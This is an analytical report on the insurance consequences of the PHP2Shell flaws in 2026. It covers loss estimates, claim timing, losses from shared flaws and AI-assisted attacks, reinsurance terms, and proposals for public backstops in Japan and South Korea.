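PHP2Shell was a separate event from the breaches in Japan and South Korea, although the two overlapped in late October. Four South Korean banks had disclosed leaks by October 2, about two weeks before the first known attempts to use the flaws. The timing doesn't rule out a connection for breaches after October 17, but it isn't evidence of one.

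### What analysts expect it to cost

Most of the early losses came from companies that took their own services offline as a precaution, rather than from breaches, according to the reinsurance broker Marsh Re (Cueto, 2026, *PHP2Shell shutdowns test cyber policy triggers*). Crawford, which handles claims for insurers, warned that going offline to patch is not automatically a covered loss (Recamara, 2026, *Critical PHP flaws put cyber policy waiting periods and security conditions in focus*).

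A bank like Mizuho, which closed services as a precaution, might be unable to claim for lost income if its policy pays only after an actual attack or if the closure was shorter than the policy's waiting period.

Analysts expect later losses to be spread out. CyberCube called PHP2Shell a long-tail risk that would shrink as companies installed fixes, and did not expect a single catastrophe. William Altman of CyberCube said that most of the publicly available attack code didn't work. Moody's also found in its initial assessment that several groups were using the flaws separately, which makes one concentrated wave of claims less likely, according to Actuarial Post's *PHP2Shell*.

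AM Best, a rating agency that specializes in insurers, was more worried. It warned that attackers might break into systems and wait before acting, and that lawsuits could further delay the final cost. AM Best also expects losses on directors and officers insurance, which pays when shareholders or others sue a company's managers. If it is right, an insurer that adds up only its cyber policies will underestimate its exposure.

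Moody's reassurance is more about timing than total cost. A hundred break-ins spread over six months can cost as much as a hundred in one week, but insurers would have more time to handle the claims and change terms as policies came up for renewal.

The slow pace of patching supports AM Best's concern. Only about a third of identifiable PHP installations run versions that the October fixes cover, so many owners have to upgrade before they can apply them. The median company that Moody's rates takes 87 days to fix half of the flaws on its networks that attackers are known to exploit. Companies probably fix a flaw as well known as PHP2Shell faster.

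Some insurers already make cover depend on patching. One Chubb policy clause gives customers 45 days to patch a published flaw. If that period began when the PHP2Shell patches were released, it ends on December 5. A company that patches at the median pace in Moody's figures would often miss such a deadline.

Glyn Thoms, who leads cyber insurance at the broker WTW, concluded from the episode that insurers should ask how fast a company can find and patch flaws, whether it can investigate a possible intrusion, and how it manages suppliers that run the same software. The supplier question deserves more attention than it usually gets. Among Moody's-rated organizations that had a cyber incident, the share affected through a third party rose from 19% in 2020 to 39% in 2025.

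*Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) reported fears of billions of dollars in claims from an event of this kind. Two large outages offer a comparison. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, the security firm that later traced the attacker in South Korea, affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. In November 2026 a mistake during a network upgrade severely disrupted Microsoft 365, which includes email and office software, for about 18 hours. Estimates of insurance losses from the Microsoft outage ranged from $100 million to $700 million. The Microsoft figures come from Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026).

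| Event | Who made the estimate | Insured losses worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Microsoft 365 outage, 2026 | CyberCube | probably under $100 million, at most $350 million |
| Microsoft 365 outage, 2026 | Morningstar DBRS, a rating agency | $300 million to $500 million |
| Microsoft 365 outage, 2026 | Acrisure, a broker | $700 million |

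CyberCube's low estimate for Microsoft assumes that policies pay only if they cover accidental failures at an outside provider, usually after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours. It also assumes that most companies can keep selling without email. Even for an outage with a known cause and duration, the highest estimate was seven times the lowest.

The top figure for CrowdStrike is about 9% of the roughly $17 billion that companies worldwide spend on cyber insurance each year, a total implied by Munich Re's estimate. But neither outage involved stolen data or a ransom demand, so a wave of break-ins through PHP could be much more expensive for each company affected.

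### Late claims or few claims

By November 4, two weeks after the patches, insurers had not received many claims. Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer at the cyber insurer Coalition, argued in a November 2 blog post that this was normal because claims always lag behind attacks by weeks.

The argument depends on the difference between crashing a server and controlling it. Henriques says crashing a vulnerable server takes an afternoon, but taking control of it takes weeks or months. A common defense called address space layout randomization places parts of a program at unpredictable locations in memory, so the attacker doesn't know where to find the code they need. Servers also run many versions of PHP with different settings, and an attack that works on one combination fails on the next. After a break-in, a company may not notice anything until the attacker steals data or leaves a ransom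 note weeks later.

Coalition has a commercial interest in warning that the danger has not passed, because it sells cyber insurance and a service that scans customers' systems for such flaws. But the technical explanation fits what happened in October. Customers of one firewall maker probably run fairly similar versions of PHP, so an attacker can reuse the same method against many of them. WordPress sites vary much more. If this explains why attackers got into firewalls and not WordPress sites, insurers should worry more about widely used products that contain PHP than about websites in general.

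OffSec, a security training company, thinks the delay could be shorter. It says researchers have already built attacks that get past the memory defense, and that a team at the security firm Wiz used AI to do in a week what once took a top team months. A shorter delay would make PHP2Shell more dangerous, but it would weaken Henriques's explanation for the lack of claims. If criminals could have built working attacks by early November, few claims in December would suggest that many of them had failed or chosen other targets.

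It is unclear whether the claims had arrived by early December. Tokio Marine and Sompo reported sharp rises in total cyber claims for October, but those figures are too early and too broad to be conclusive. Under Henriques's loose timetable, attackers take months to gain control and weeks more to send a ransom note, so the first large claims could come as late as spring 2027. A lack of claims in December would therefore be only weak evidence against the argument.

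### A shared flaw and a shared tool

A cheap AI tool such as ARTEX can also lead to many claims, because one attacker can use it to try to break into many companies at once, even if they have no software in common. One company may have an old server, another a weak password and a third a careless supplier.

Hinton (2026), in *AI Wrote This Ransomware Crew's Tools. Stolen Passwords Got It In*, describes an example from outside Japan and South Korea. The security firm SOCRadar found an open server belonging to an operator tied to the ransomware group n0n. The operator had spent about $7,216 using AI to write tools, and the files linked the operator to at least 23 organizations in 14 countries, which works out to about $314 per organization. At least 19 of the organizations had been broken into, and every entry that SOCRadar could trace involved a weak or stolen password.

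Each victim could have protected itself from this operator with ordinary precautions, though patching one program would not have stopped the attacks. PHP2Shell could leave even a careful company vulnerable until the patch was ready, but the company could then fix the problem in a day.

In the invented example, suppose a new tool leaves the insurer unsure whether each customer's yearly chance of a claim is 1% or 3%, with both equally likely. The expected loss is again ¥2 billion. The standard deviation is about ¥1.1 billion, well above the ¥0.44 billion for independent claims but only about a third of the ¥3.2 billion for the shared flaw. Even at 3%, the year's claims would cost about ¥3 billion, compared with ¥24 billion in the bad year. The insurer can then raise prices at renewal, but it has no time to do so when a flaw hits every customer in one week.

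Moody's uses the term "multi-client targeted attacks" for attacks that hit several of an insurer's clients without becoming a catastrophe. It says they mostly threaten a year's earnings at large insurers with varied customers, but may be worse than the disasters in an insurer's models if its customer group is narrow. This may be relevant in Japan, where GMO found attack servers with targets grouped by industry. An insurer that covered mainly brokerages or retailers could have had several customers on the same list.

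GMO attributes eight leaks at Japanese companies to one group, and CrowdStrike traced attacks on South Korean financial firms to a single address. There is no public evidence that these attacks produced linked insured losses. Establishing a link would require knowing which victims had policies, whether they claimed and what their insurers paid, and neither country's insurers have published claims sorted by attacker or tool. The most likely sources of linked claims in Japan are the break-ins at Scala and IDC Frontier, where the clients shared a supplier.

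A series of linked attacks can also complicate reinsurance. For example, an insurer might make 30 payouts of ¥100 million each and have a reinsurer that pays only after a single event has cost the insurer ¥1 billion. The reinsurer would have to contribute if the contract treated the payouts as one event, but would pay nothing if it treated them as 30 separate events. A shared flaw makes it easier to argue that the attacks were one event, but the outcome depends on the contract's wording.

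AI may also make shared flaws more common. More than 72,800 software flaws were catalogued in the first nine months of 2026, 106% more than in the same period of 2025. Most will never cause an insurance claim, and some of the increase may come from better reporting. But insurers can no longer assume that flaws like PHP2Shell will stay as rare as they were.

### Who could carry an extreme loss

Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, thinks private companies can't cover the worst cyber losses alone. In September 2026 its research institute and the London School of Economics published a study that describes extreme cyber accumulation, in which one event causes many claims at once, as beyond private capacity "by definition", according to Hinton's *Swiss Re* (2026). One reason for concern is that the economy depends on very few providers. Three companies controlled 70% of global cloud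 infrastructure in 2024, and three process 97% of credit card transactions.

The study proposes sharing such losses among insurers, reinsurers, investors and governments. Investors would buy insurance-linked securities, typically bonds that pay interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. In the hypothetical ¥24 billion year, the insurer might pay the first ¥4 billion, reinsurers the next ¥8 billion, investors the next ¥4 billion and the state the last ¥8 billion. If such a year happens once every 50 years, the state's average cost is ¥160 million a year, which it could recover through a fee on insurers.

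If Swiss Re defines "extreme" losses as those too large for the private sector, its claim that private insurers cannot cover them is true by definition. The more useful question is how large a loss insurers could manage. As a reinsurer, Swiss Re would also benefit if governments took on the most dangerous part of the risk.

Payout limits are the main reason to think Japan's insurers could manage quite a large number of claims from one flaw. The country had about 345,000 cyber contracts in the 2025 financial year. If 1% of them led to a full payout of ¥100 million, near the low end of standard limits, the bill would be ¥345 billion before reinsurance. That is well under half of what Tokio Marine alone earned in the nine months to December 2025, so the industry could probably absorb it. If 10% of contracts led to full payouts, the bill would be ¥3.45 trillion, which would be far more serious.

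South Korea's market is smaller, but a few large policies dominate it. CyberCube's *Projecting Cyber Insurance Growth* estimates that US insurers needed $20 billion of capital in 2023 to withstand a cyber event expected once in 250 years, or 2.5 times their $8 billion in premiums. At that ratio, the five large South Korean insurers would need about ₩131 billion, based on their 2025 premiums. A full payout on SK Telecom's ₩100 billion policy would use up about three-quarters of that. The US ratio is therefore probably too low for South Korea, where insurers depend heavily on foreign reinsurers to spread such large risks.

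Insurers can reduce the danger further by limiting coverage and choosing customers with better security. Some policies have a lower limit for events that hit many companies at once, and how common such limits become will help determine how much capital the industry needs, according to InsuranceERM's *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks*, an article that CyberCube sponsored. Spangler's *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube publication, estimates that strong patching, separated networks and reliable backups can cut the most extreme modeled losses by up to 57%. Unlike a lower limit, these measures also reduce the customer's loss.

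Policy limits protect insurers by leaving losses above the limit with customers. If a flaw cost each of 3,450 Japanese companies ¥500 million and each policy had a ¥100 million limit, insurers would pay ¥345 billion. They would survive that, but the companies would bear about ¥1.4 trillion, and some might fail.

State support that covers only insurers' losses would do little for those companies, and nothing for the many small firms without a policy. The case for a public scheme in Japan or South Korea is therefore fairly weak at today's limits. It would be stronger if the government required insurers to offer higher limits in return, since they keep limits low partly because they fear many claims at once. The government would also have to require basic security, because insurers that expect the state to pay for the worst year have less reason to check whether their customers patch their software.
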